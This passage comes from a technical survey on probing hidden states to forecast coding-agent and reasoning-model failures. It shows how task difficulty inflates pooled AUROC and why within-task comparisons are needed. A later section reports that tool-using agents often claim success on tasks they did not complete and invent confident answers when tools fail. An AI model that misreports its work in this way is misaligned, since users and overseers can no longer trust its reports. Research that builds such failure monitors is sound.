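The two correctness probes lost only 0.04 to 0.09 compared with probes trained on the benchmark itself. The parsing probe dropped to near chance in both directions, possibly because it had learned to recognize languages or projects on Pro. All these figures use the layer that did best on the new benchmark, so they slightly overstate how well the probes transfer.

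The transfer rules out that the correctness probes merely memorized tasks or projects, but they may still be recognizing hard problems, because signs of difficulty can carry over too. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) studied this with single programs. They had two open models write ten programs for each problem and trained probes to predict which programs would pass. One probe used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and another used the hidden state at the end of the finished program. They trained the probes on one programming language and tested them on the same language or a different one.

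| Model | Hidden state taken at | Same language, pooled | Same language, within a problem | New language, pooled | New language, within a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of program | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |

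For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did as well as one given the solution. The probe on gpt-oss could distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same problem, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.781, but it lost much of this ability in a new language.

Campos and colleagues also tested their probes on benchmarks other than the ones they were trained on. On Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on algorithm puzzles scored 0.656 on practical tasks that use software libraries, compared with 0.688 for a probe trained on such tasks. The loss is small, like those Silva and colleagues found. Campos and colleagues attribute most of the successful transfer to the probes recognizing problems the model tends to fail.

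An agent's hidden states contain more information than those of a model writing one program, because they also reflect files, error messages and test output. The coding-agent probes may therefore detect more about the particular attempt, but the transfer scores are all pooled over tasks, so they cannot show whether the probes do.

### Predicting the program many turns later

For the look-ahead experiment, Silva and colleagues trained a separate probe for each distance k, the number of turns between the hidden state and the program the probe judges. k ranged from 0, where the probe judges the current program, to 50.

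The AUROC for passing all tests, with Laguna, fell quickly at first and then flattened:

| Turns ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.77 | about 0.82 |
| 25 | about 0.55 | about 0.65 |
| 50 | about 0.52 | about 0.60 |

The curves for partial correctness had the same shape, and so did those for Qwen. Silva and colleagues say the scores were above chance for at least 25 turns at almost every layer.

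The scores at k = 0 are higher than the 0.727 and 0.732 in the earlier table because this experiment uses different tokens, although the model, property and benchmarks are the same. A forecast 50 turns ahead can only be checked if the run continues for another 50 turns, so the experiment leaves out the last 50 turns of every run, which excludes runs of 50 turns or fewer entirely. Between 40% and 60% of the runs remain. Since no run exceeds 100 turns, all the tokens used come from the first 50 turns.

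Leaving out short runs alone changed the AUROC by about 0.04 on Verified and 0.09 on Pro. At 25 turns on Verified, the AUROC is only about 0.05 above chance. Silva and colleagues repeated the experiment with a maximum distance of 15 turns, which keeps 90% to 99% of the runs, and got the same curve over that range, so leaving out short runs does not explain the steep early fall.

### How far a probe gets without foresight

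The forecasts look like anticipation only if the program changes between the forecast and the test, and usually it changes little. Cim and colleagues measured these changes for Laguna on Verified. In the runs that reached a correct version, the median first edit to the project's code came at turn 36, and in 70% of these runs that edit was already correct. The median successful run then went on for 57 more turns. Only 4% of those later turns edited the code, and 84% of the runs that had reached a correct version kept it to the end. Cim and colleagues used a different agent program, OpenHands, with a limit of 250 turns, so the timing will differ somewhat in Silva and colleagues' runs.

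A rough calculation shows how well a probe with no foresight would do. In a successful run with the median figures from Cim and colleagues, the program becomes correct at turn 38 and the run ends at turn 95. The calculation assumes that the code is wrong before turn 38 and stays correct afterward. The look-ahead experiment would use turns 1 to 45 of this run.

For a forecast 25 turns ahead, the right answer is "correct" at turns 13 to 45, which makes 33 turns. At eight of these, turns 38 to 45, the program is already correct. Now suppose that a probe detects only the present state of the program, and that it ranks a correct program above an incorrect one 77% of the time, as Laguna's probe did at k = 0. It has this advantage at the eight turns. At the other 25 the program is still wrong, so the probe can only guess. Its AUROC for the forecast is

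(8/33) · 0.77 + (25/33) · 0.5 = 0.57

At 50 turns ahead, the right answer is "correct" at all 45 turns, and the same calculation gives 0.55. The next table compares this imaginary probe's scores with the measured ones. For Pro, the calculation uses the same run but starts from an AUROC of 0.82.

| Turns ahead | Verified, no foresight | Verified, measured | Pro, no foresight | Pro, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
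| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The two columns agree at zero by construction. Beyond zero, a probe with no information about the future reproduces both the fall and the plateau. On Verified it scores slightly higher than the real probes, so the Verified result is no evidence of anticipation.

On Pro, the real probes score 0.04 to 0.07 higher. Part of this gap may come from when the program first becomes correct. Cim and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-Coder, reached its first correct version at a median of turn 22 under mini-swe-agent and turn 30 under OpenHands. If the program in the example became correct at turn 28 instead of 38, the probe without foresight would score 0.63 on Pro at both distances, close to the measured 0.65 and 0.60. However, the same change would raise its Verified scores to 0.61, well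 above the measured ones. The calculation shows that an AUROC of 0.65 at 25 turns is possible with almost no foresight, but it is too crude to show that the Pro result contains none.

### Hard tasks and the plateau

A second possible explanation for the plateau is that the probe recognizes easy tasks. At a distance of 50 turns, the label in the example is "correct" at every turn that counts, so it no longer changes within the run and is almost the same as the run's final outcome. A probe that recognized easy tasks would then score about equally well, above 0.5, at any large distance, which fits the flat part of the curve.

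There is good reason to think that hidden states contain information about test results before an agent has edited anything. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, which forecasts a program's test results from the prompt, still reached 0.842 without the part of the hidden state that varied linearly with prompt length. That test used single programs and a small model, but a description of a bug in a large project probably also contains signs of how hard the bug is to fix.

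Difficulty could also explain why the plateau is higher on Pro (0.60) than on Verified (0.52). Pro mixes several programming languages and kinds of project. If the agent's success rate varies more across these than across Verified's Python projects, recognizing the kind of task would help more with predicting test results on Pro.

### What counts as looking ahead

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) studies shorter forecasts and describes two reasons why a hidden state might predict later text. Under the "pre-caching" hypothesis, the model computes something that is useless for the next token but will help with a later one. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, it computes only what it needs for the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later. The experiments mostly supported breadcrumbs in small models such as GPT-2, but pre-caching became more important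 in larger models.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested the same question on Gemma 2, an open model from Google. It trained linear maps to predict tokens a few positions ahead and checked which features of the hidden state the maps relied on. Features the model had learned for predicting later tokens contributed less than features it had learned for predicting the next one, which again supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

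These experiments cover a few tokens, while 25 turns of a median run are about 17,000 tokens. The results therefore apply to coding agents only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. An agent that has just fixed a bug needs to track that its tests now pass in order to decide whether to stop. Because the code seldom changes afterward, that information also predicts the test results 25 turns later.

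The choice of baseline matters when testing probes that predict later results. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text, as a control for probes that predict the rhyming word of a line of verse before the model writes the line. At eight tokens ahead, the control probes did no better in any of three models than a rule based only on how often each token occurs. Silva and colleagues compared their look-ahead probes with chance (an AUROC of 0.5). A comparable simple baseline would forecast that the program will stay as it is, for example by using the k = 0 probe to predict the results 25 turns later. If that baseline did as well as the probe trained for that distance, the look-ahead training would have added nothing.

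Silva and colleagues also caution that their probes show what information the hidden states contain, but not whether the agent uses it when it chooses its next edit. They suggest testing this by steering along the probe's direction and measuring the effect on the edit.

A more direct test of anticipation would score the probe only on turns at which the program is still wrong, measuring how well it distinguishes turns that precede a successful fix from those that don't. In the example run, the positive cases at a distance of 25 would be turns 13 to 37. A probe that detects only the present state of the code would drop to 0.5. Silva and colleagues don't report this score, although they labeled every edit and could compute it. Their look-ahead curves mix turns at which the label changes with turns at which it stays the same.

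Even this test would not control for task difficulty, because a wrong program is more likely to get fixed on an easy task than on a hard one. Only comparing runs of the same task can remove the effect of difficulty, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues later did with the Verified runs.

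## Separating hard tasks from failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use two Django repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified to explain how a monitor can have a high pooled AUROC without detecting a single failing run. One coding agent attempted each task ten times, and solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A forecaster that ignores everything the agent does and uses each task's failure rate as the risk score would give every attempt at the easy task 0.1 and every attempt at the hard one 0.9.

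The 20 attempts include ten failures and ten successes, which form 100 pairs.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Higher risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Failed run |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Successful run |

If each tie counts as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The 18 ties are the pairs in which both runs attempted the same task, so the within-task AUROC is 0.5.

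### The share of same-task pairs

Let w be the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. Pooled AUROC is the average credit over all pairs, so it is a weighted average of the credit on same-task pairs and the credit on all the others:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × cross-task

In the Django example, w is 0.18. The forecaster ranks 81 of the 82 cross-task pairs correctly, a fraction of 0.988, so the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

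For a whole benchmark, w is

w = Σ(P·N)/(ΣP · ΣN)

where P and N are the numbers of failures and successes at one task, and each sum runs over all tasks. Adding a task adds a few same-task pairs and a great many cross-task pairs. If every task has the same number of attempts, w is largest when the failures fall evenly across the tasks, and it then equals 1 divided by the number of tasks. A benchmark of 500 such tasks therefore cannot have a w above 0.002. The real values are lower still, because many tasks always succeed or always fail and supply no same-task pairs.

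Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyzed four sets of repeated runs. Three involve SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work in a code repository; SWE-rebench, a large collection of repair tasks; and LiveClawBench, which tests assistants in ten domains. The fourth is the Verified runs of Silva and colleagues.

| Set | Models | Runs | Tasks | Model–task combinations with both outcomes | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
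| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models, 8 to 405 billion parameters | 80,036 | 3,591 | 926 | 0.00025 |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1,741 | 0.00003 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 500 | 0.00009 |
| Silva and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 203 | 0.00068 |
| Silva and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 174 | at most 0.00068 |

With w at 0.00068, improving a probe from chance to perfect ranking on same-task pairs would raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.00034. A real signal about the run would also help the probe rank cross-task pairs, but we cannot tell from pooled AUROC how much of that ranking comes from the signal and how much from task difficulty.

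Within-task AUROC is biased toward tasks of middling difficulty, because they supply more pairs of a failed run and a successful run. With ten attempts per task, a task with five failures supplies 25 pairs, and a task with one failure supplies nine. A task supplies no pairs unless its attempts include both outcomes. If an agent solves a task with probability q, this happens in r attempts with probability 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, the probability is 27% with three attempts, as in LiveClawBench, and 65% with ten.

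### Forecasting without looking at the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call a forecaster like the one in the Django example a difficulty oracle. It scores each run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the same task. On the SWE-agent runs, the oracle had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.746 for a predictor that read the first 20 turns of each run. The oracle's within-task AUROC on those runs was 0.500. Its pooled AUROC was 0.974 on SWE-rebench, and the median over the models in LiveClawBench was 0.985.

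The oracle's within-task score is 0.500 by definition, because for this score it uses the plain failure rate, which is the same for all attempts at a task. The pooled score requires leaving out the run's own result, but doing that here would distort the comparison. If an agent solved a task in five of ten attempts, the other nine attempts include five successes when the run failed and four when it succeeded. The oracle would then predict a lower failure rate for every failed run than for every successful one, giving an AUROC of 0.

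The oracle is useful for comparison but can't serve as a monitor, because it needs earlier attempts with known results. Forecasters that use only what is available before a run begins do less well than the oracle, but they can still beat predictors that watch the run. One such forecaster, which used the problem text and repository name, had a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. LiveClawBench tasks come labeled with one of three difficulty tiers, which had failure rates of 31%, 71% and 96%. The tier and domain alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.732 to 0.752 for predictors that read the early turns.

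Watching the whole run improves failure prediction only a little once the record of earlier attempts is available. On LiveClawBench, predictions from that record alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding the complete current run raised it to 0.923. The Brier score stayed at 0.103, so the predicted probabilities were no more accurate overall.

The pattern extends beyond coding to tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A score based only on each task's failure rate could reach 0.941 to 0.976 in the four domains, but that rate includes the result of the run being scored. When the rate was estimated only from the task's other attempts, of which there were only about three, the median over 18 combinations of domain, model and settings was 0.855.

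Pooled scores can mislead even when the aim is to predict difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) collected 415,470 outcomes from 17 agent benchmarks and found that a forecaster's AUROC on individual outcomes can stay high while its estimates of task difficulty are poor. This can happen, for example, when the forecaster recognizes which agents are strong.

### Hidden states compared within one task

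The model might hold information internally that its visible behaviour doesn't show, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained probes on the runs of the two coding models. They cut each run after turn 1, 3, 5 or 10 and passed the stored tokens through the model again. They then took the hidden state of the last token the agent had written, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. For each of the 16 combinations of turn and layer, they trained a separate logistic regression to predict whether the run would fail. They split the data by task and chose the probes' weight penalty using only training data.

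| | Laguna-XS.2 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with both outcomes | 142 | 174 |
| Mean within-task AUROC | 0.513 | 0.509 |
| Combinations significantly above chance | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (0.551) |

The probes performed close to chance on both models. The significance tests correct for the number of comparisons. The Laguna figures probably overrepresent short runs, because a memory limit excluded the longer ones.

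A much simpler predictor, based on the number of tokens so far, its logarithm, and the number of turns, beat the probes on pooled AUROC. On Laguna it scored higher than the best probe by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Every run has the same number of turns at a given cut, so the lead must come from the amount of text. A long problem description or a long first command may be a sign of a hard task. Within tasks, the length predictor scored 0.502 to 0.503, about chance.

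A linear model could also recover the length of the run from the hidden states almost perfectly (R² up to 0.98) and identify the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. A probe that must separate failures from successes across 500 tasks can therefore perform fairly well by recognizing the repository.

Several controls tested the procedure. When the researchers added a feature that encoded the outcome, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000. Random noise and shuffled labels gave scores near chance, and a separate implementation of the within-task score agreed to nine decimal places. These controls make a programming mistake unlikely. They don't show that the probe could find a faint pattern among 2,048 numbers, since a feature that encodes the outcome is much easier to find.

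The size of the data limits how weak a signal the experiment could detect. For Laguna the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true value must lie about 2.80 standard errors from chance (1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the 80%). That is

0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554

A true within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more would therefore probably have shown up, whereas one of 0.53 could easily have gone unnoticed.

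The pooled AUROC on Laguna was only about 0.62, which was 0.107 above the within-task score. The early probes on coding runs were already weak when pooled across tasks, and most of their small advantage over chance disappeared within tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that task difficulty explains the performance of a strong early probe.

### Later turns and weaker agents

Some of the data contain a signal about the particular run, but the evidence for when it appears comes from visible behaviour, not hidden states. The predictors used features such as message lengths, error words, repeated actions and the variety of tools. On the SWE-agent runs, their predictions improved steadily with more turns.

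| Turns observed | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Runs that end early drop out of the later rows, which could distort the trend. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore followed only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. In this fixed group the within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement is not just an effect of shorter runs dropping out.

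It did not happen on SWE-rebench, where the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled score stayed between 0.660 and 0.672. Using the same eight features on both sets changed the SWE-agent curve by at most 0.035, so the choice of features doesn't explain the difference. The strength of the agents might explain it, since SWE-rebench used a model with 480 billion parameters, while the SWE-agent runs came from older Llama models that failed 83% of the time.

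Two comparisons support this explanation. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, a model's capability correlated at −0.66 with the within-task AUROC on its runs. On the SWE-agent runs, the score after ten turns was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. A weak agent probably fails in visible ways, such as repeating an invalid command, while a strong one may submit a plausible repair that misses a case in the hidden tests.

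The LiveClawBench scores for single models are rough. If the 500 usable model–task combinations were spread evenly, each model would have about 29 combinations, each with two pairs, and the standard error under guessing would be about 0.08. The scores of the two strongest models, 0.444 and 0.490, would then be within one standard error of chance, while the weakest model's 0.832 would be well above it. The models also differ in more than capability, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat the result only as an association.

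They also tested monitors from other groups. EarlyEval, which forecasts outcomes so that a benchmark run can stop early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. At that point every attempt at a task looks the same, so the within-task score was 0.500. The within-task score was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run, while the pooled score had reached 0.77.

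Another monitor, which turns a run into a sequence of states, had a published AUROC of 0.799 on complete SWE-agent runs, and a reconstruction reached 0.806. After one turn, the reconstruction scored 0.565 with all tasks pooled and 0.507 among runs of the same task. The original method makes its early forecasts after a fixed fraction of the run. The reconstruction scored 0.630 after a quarter of the run, but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of the run. The run's final length alone scored 0.614. The higher score after a quarter of the run therefore came largely from the final length, which is unavailable while a run is in progress.

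### The same test on reasoning traces

Collecting many attempts at each task is hard with agents but easy with a model that answers questions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) applied the within-task comparison to reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Joey David had reported in 2025 that a probe could predict from the first four tokens of a trace whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84.

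Bulut rebuilt this experiment with a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. To recover the hidden states, Bulut ran the stored text through a compressed copy of the model. The pooled score used eight attempts per problem, 1,024 in all. The within-problem score used all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures.

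The table also includes a probe that Bulut trained after seeing the main result. Bulut first subtracted the average hidden state of each problem's attempts, so that the probe could not learn to recognize the problem.

| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC | Within-problem, averages subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
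| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

At four tokens, the rebuilt probe matched the published score, but within problems it scored 0.496, which is about chance. The 95% interval is 0.466 to 0.527, so any average within-problem signal must be small. A score based on how often the model solved each problem in its other 255 attempts reached 0.981 on the same runs.

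The pooled score also fell quickly, although the set of runs stayed the same up to token 128. Bulut attributes this to the last token's hidden state, which mostly reflects the question at first but retains less information about it as the model writes. An agent's run differs because each turn adds new text about the task, and in the SWE-agent runs the pooled score rose over time.

The probe with the averages subtracted did find a weak signal later in the trace. Its score was 0.556 at token 32, with an interval of 0.522 to 0.588, and stayed slightly above 0.5 at most later points. To use this method on a new problem, a monitor would need several attempts at that problem to compute the average.

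Bulut trained a separate probe for each problem. In three of the 22 problems, the probes scored 0.78 to 0.92 after only four tokens. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with almost no reasoning. In the third, successes and failures were similar in length, so they probably differed in content. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. The probes found no signal on problems that the model failed in more than 200 of 256 attempts.

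Bulut also ran a test, planned in advance, on new traces from two small models. A forecaster using only the question's level, topic and text statistics, and the model's identity, had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, some from hidden states, raised it to 0.85. With only 33 test runs, the interval for this gain is −0.054 to +0.167, so the result is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one.

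A final check used 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Predicting each result from the other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt to learn from. This method uses neither the question nor the answer, yet its score is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 published for probes of hidden states in reasoning models.

### Difficulty before the answer begins

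Difficulty can explain the pooled results only if hidden states contain information about it early on. There is good evidence that they do, even before the model has written a word. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) studied this in several families of open models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compared how hard school students found a set of mathematics contest problems with how often the model itself solved them.

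The researchers measured how well a linear probe ranked the problems, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for none. The table shows the range of scores across five combinations of model and reasoning effort.

| Predictor | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Words in the question | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
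| Length of the question | 0.15 | 0.19 to 0.30 |

The probe outperformed simple text features, so hidden states contain more information about difficulty than those features do. But the model's own success rate was harder to predict than the students', and it became harder as the model reasoned for longer. With gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0% between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, while the probe's AUROC for predicting success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

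On programming problems, the probe had at most a small advantage over a word-based predictor. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe scored 0.91 and the word-based predictor 0.86. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word-based predictor did slightly better, with 0.83 against 0.81.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide the best evidence that such probes also pick up what a particular model knows. For Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier trained on trivia using only the question text scored 0.759 on trivia and 0.672 on questions about cities, while their probe scored 0.826 and 0.880. Difficulty in this sense depends on both the task and the model, which is why Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compare only runs that share both.

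Like the prompt probes of Ke and colleagues, the probes in both studies give every attempt at a question the same score, so their within-task AUROC is always 0.5.

Hidden states may be better for predicting what a model will do than whether it will be right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictors that used only the prompt. The hidden states added at most about three percentage points of accuracy when predicting correctness, and the gain within a single category of question was consistent with zero. They added 7.4 points over a word-based predictor when predicting whether the model would refuse or make up an answer. The paper's explanation is that the model itself decides whether to refuse, so the decision must appear somewhere in its computation, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model. A coding agent's success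 similarly depends on tests that it never sees.

### The conflict with the early-turn results

Ruan and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after a single turn of the crafting game. The coding probes had a pooled score of about 0.62 over their early turns and were close to chance within tasks. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap in scores.

The first-turn scores in the crafting game come almost entirely from cross-task pairs. The value of w is at most 0.01 in the game, which has 100 tasks, and 0.005 in the web shop, which has 200. A probe could therefore score 0.86 without any within-task skill, and recipe depth alone could produce most of that score. Both results can be correct, because a probe can recognize hard tasks well without being able to tell attempts at the same task apart.

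Differences in the agents may also contribute to the gap. Ruan and colleagues used small models, and weaker agents seem to fail more predictably in the behavioural data. But even for the weakest Llama model in the SWE-agent runs, behavioural predictions scored only 0.636 within tasks after ten turns. Model strength alone would explain the gap only if hidden states held far more run-specific information than behaviour does.

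Runs progress at very different speeds in different environments. More than a third of the runs in Ruan and colleagues' data finish within two turns, and a web-shop run has at most ten. Cim and colleagues found that, in coding runs that eventually reached a correct version, Laguna made its first edit at a median of turn 36. After ten turns, a typical coding agent is still reading files and has made no mistake for a probe to detect, while a shopping agent may already have chosen the wrong product.

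Text length predicted failure better than the probes did on the coding runs. In the crafting game and the web shop, however, the behavioural monitor, which included the length of the text so far, was barely better than chance after one turn. The probes there must have detected something other than length, though what they detected could still be a property of the task.

The web-shop result, where one probe's score rose from 0.591 to 0.896 in two turns, remains the best candidate for a real early signal about the run. The rise doesn't prove that the signal reflects the run rather than the difficulty of the task, because Bulut's pooled score moved by 0.3 while the within-problem score hardly changed.

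A within-task score from the existing crafting runs would show whether the predictor detects failing runs or only hard tasks. If 40 of the 100 crafting tasks had both successful and failed runs, with an average of 12 success-failure pairs each, the formula that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use would give a standard error of about 0.04 for random guessing. The data could then detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.61 or more, which is less precise than the coding experiment but enough to detect an AUROC near 0.86.

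The coding result uses runs from Silva and colleagues but does not contradict their findings. They used probes to assess the program's current state at points throughout the run, whereas Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used probes to try to predict the final result from the first ten turns.

### Signals the coding experiment could have missed

There may be a weak effect, since a within-task AUROC of 0.53 would have gone undetected. The signal may also appear later in a run. On the same coding runs, behavioural features were near chance at the early cuts but reached 0.656 on complete runs, and no probe covered turns after turn 10.

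The probe may also have missed information because it read only the last token of a turn. Orgad and colleagues found that reading the exact words of an answer instead could raise the AUROC considerably. A non-linear classifier or a combination of several layers might also capture more of the information.

The training method also favoured detecting task difficulty. A probe trained on runs from many tasks mostly learns to tell tasks apart, because nearly all the useful contrasts are between tasks. Bulut's subtraction of averages is one remedy. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried another, training a predictor on behavioural features using only pairs of runs from the same task. It scored 0.526, 0.535 and 0.547 after one, three and five turns of the SWE-agent runs, a modest gain. They did not report training a predictor on hidden states this way.

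An average over 142 tasks can also hide a strong signal in a few of them, as it did in Bulut's three problems. Those few tasks could be the important ones for a user whose agent rarely fails.

One experiment has found a clear early signal that separates correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times, using only answers that had not stated a result after 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.740 on 73 held-out pairs from 43 questions, with an interval of 0.636 to 0.831. Token probabilities combined with features of the question ranked only 52% of the pairs correctly. But a simple classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens ranked 75% correctly, so the difference between the attempts was already visible in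 the text.

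## Silent failures and early commitment in tool-using agents

Many failed runs end without an error message. An airline's agent may look up a reservation, write a polite reply and pass the customer to a human colleague without changing the flight. Such a run contains little that a monitor could detect by looking for error words or repeated commands, so hidden states could be especially useful.

Agents often fail silently, claiming success on tasks they did not complete. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured these false claims in tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers. They made up 45% to 48% of failures in domains where only the agent can change the records, but 3% in a telecom domain where the customer also acts. Faulty tools can also cause silent failures. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with faulty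 tools ended in a confident invented answer because the agent accepted the bad data when it first saw it.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, define a silent failure as a run that misses its goal without an error or a crash. The failure is an omission if the agent stops while the goal is still reachable, as in the airline example, and a harmful action if some step puts the goal out of reach.

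The experiments used tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, in which an agent serves airline or retail customers and the final state of the database determines whether it succeeded. The agent was Llama-3.1-8B, and another open model wrote the customers' messages. The agent attempted 165 tasks four times each and succeeded in 64 of the 660 runs.

### Distance from successful runs

The probes in earlier sections learned from both failed and successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif used only successful ones. They recorded the hidden state at the last layer just before each of the agent's actions, and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of its 4,096 numbers over all turns of the successful runs. The score of a new turn t is its typical distance from that mean, in standard deviations:

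z_t = √( (1/d) · Σ ((h_j − μ_j)/σ_j)² )

Here h_j is the j-th number in the hidden state and d is how many numbers it contains. If the hidden state had only two numbers, the first one standard deviation from its mean and the second three standard deviations from its mean, the score would be √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.2. An ordinary turn of a successful run scores about 1.

A run's score is the highest score among its turns. The monitor flags a run that scores higher than, for example, 90% of the successful runs. When Naagarajan and Streif scored a successful run, they left it out of the reference, because including it would make the run look more similar to the reference. They call the method label-free because it needs no failed runs, although someone still has to confirm which runs succeeded.

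This is detection, not yet forecasting, because they scored only complete runs. A live monitor could raise an alarm at the first turn whose score exceeds the threshold, but they did not measure how early that would be.

### How much of the signal survives

The table compares the detector's AUROC with those of simpler methods.

| Method | Both domains | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between hidden states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
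| Number of turns | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Distance between texts | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| A language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The detector outperforms transcript length by a statistically significant margin. When Naagarajan and Streif used a regression to remove the part of the score that length could explain, the AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, which leaves about 62% of the detector's advantage over chance.

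That regression didn't control for the number of turns, which predicts failure better than length does. In the airline domain, the detector barely outperforms a count of turns. Its advantage over the turn count comes from retail, where only 18 of the 460 runs succeeded, and those could come from as few as five tasks. On an earlier set of runs with five retail successes, the detector scored 0.473 in that domain.

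Taking the highest score in a run may also give long runs higher scores, because they have more turns that could score high. Averaging the scores over the turns instead lowered the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.762 on one set of runs and from 0.810 to 0.651 on another.

The signal also weakens when the failures are completely silent. Naagarajan and Streif dropped every run in which a tool had returned an error, leaving 73 failures and 62 successes. The AUROC was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720). This is the fairest estimate for failures with no visible symptom, and it is only modestly better than chance.

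Task difficulty could account for some of what remains. The reference consists of successful runs, which come mostly from easier tasks, so a hard request might look unusual even when the agent handles it well. All the reported scores are pooled, so they cannot rule this out.

On the earlier 165 runs, the detector scored 0.781 when each successful run was left out of the reference used to score it, and an ordinary probe trained on both outcomes scored 0.793. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that the detector beats the probe, but they use its score of 0.842 from a test in which the successful runs were part of their own reference. Failure labels seem to have made little difference, perhaps because 21 successes are too few to train a probe well.

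In seven tests on other tasks, with calculator-using agents answering school mathematics and financial questions, the detector outperformed transcript length in four, matched it in one and did worse in two.

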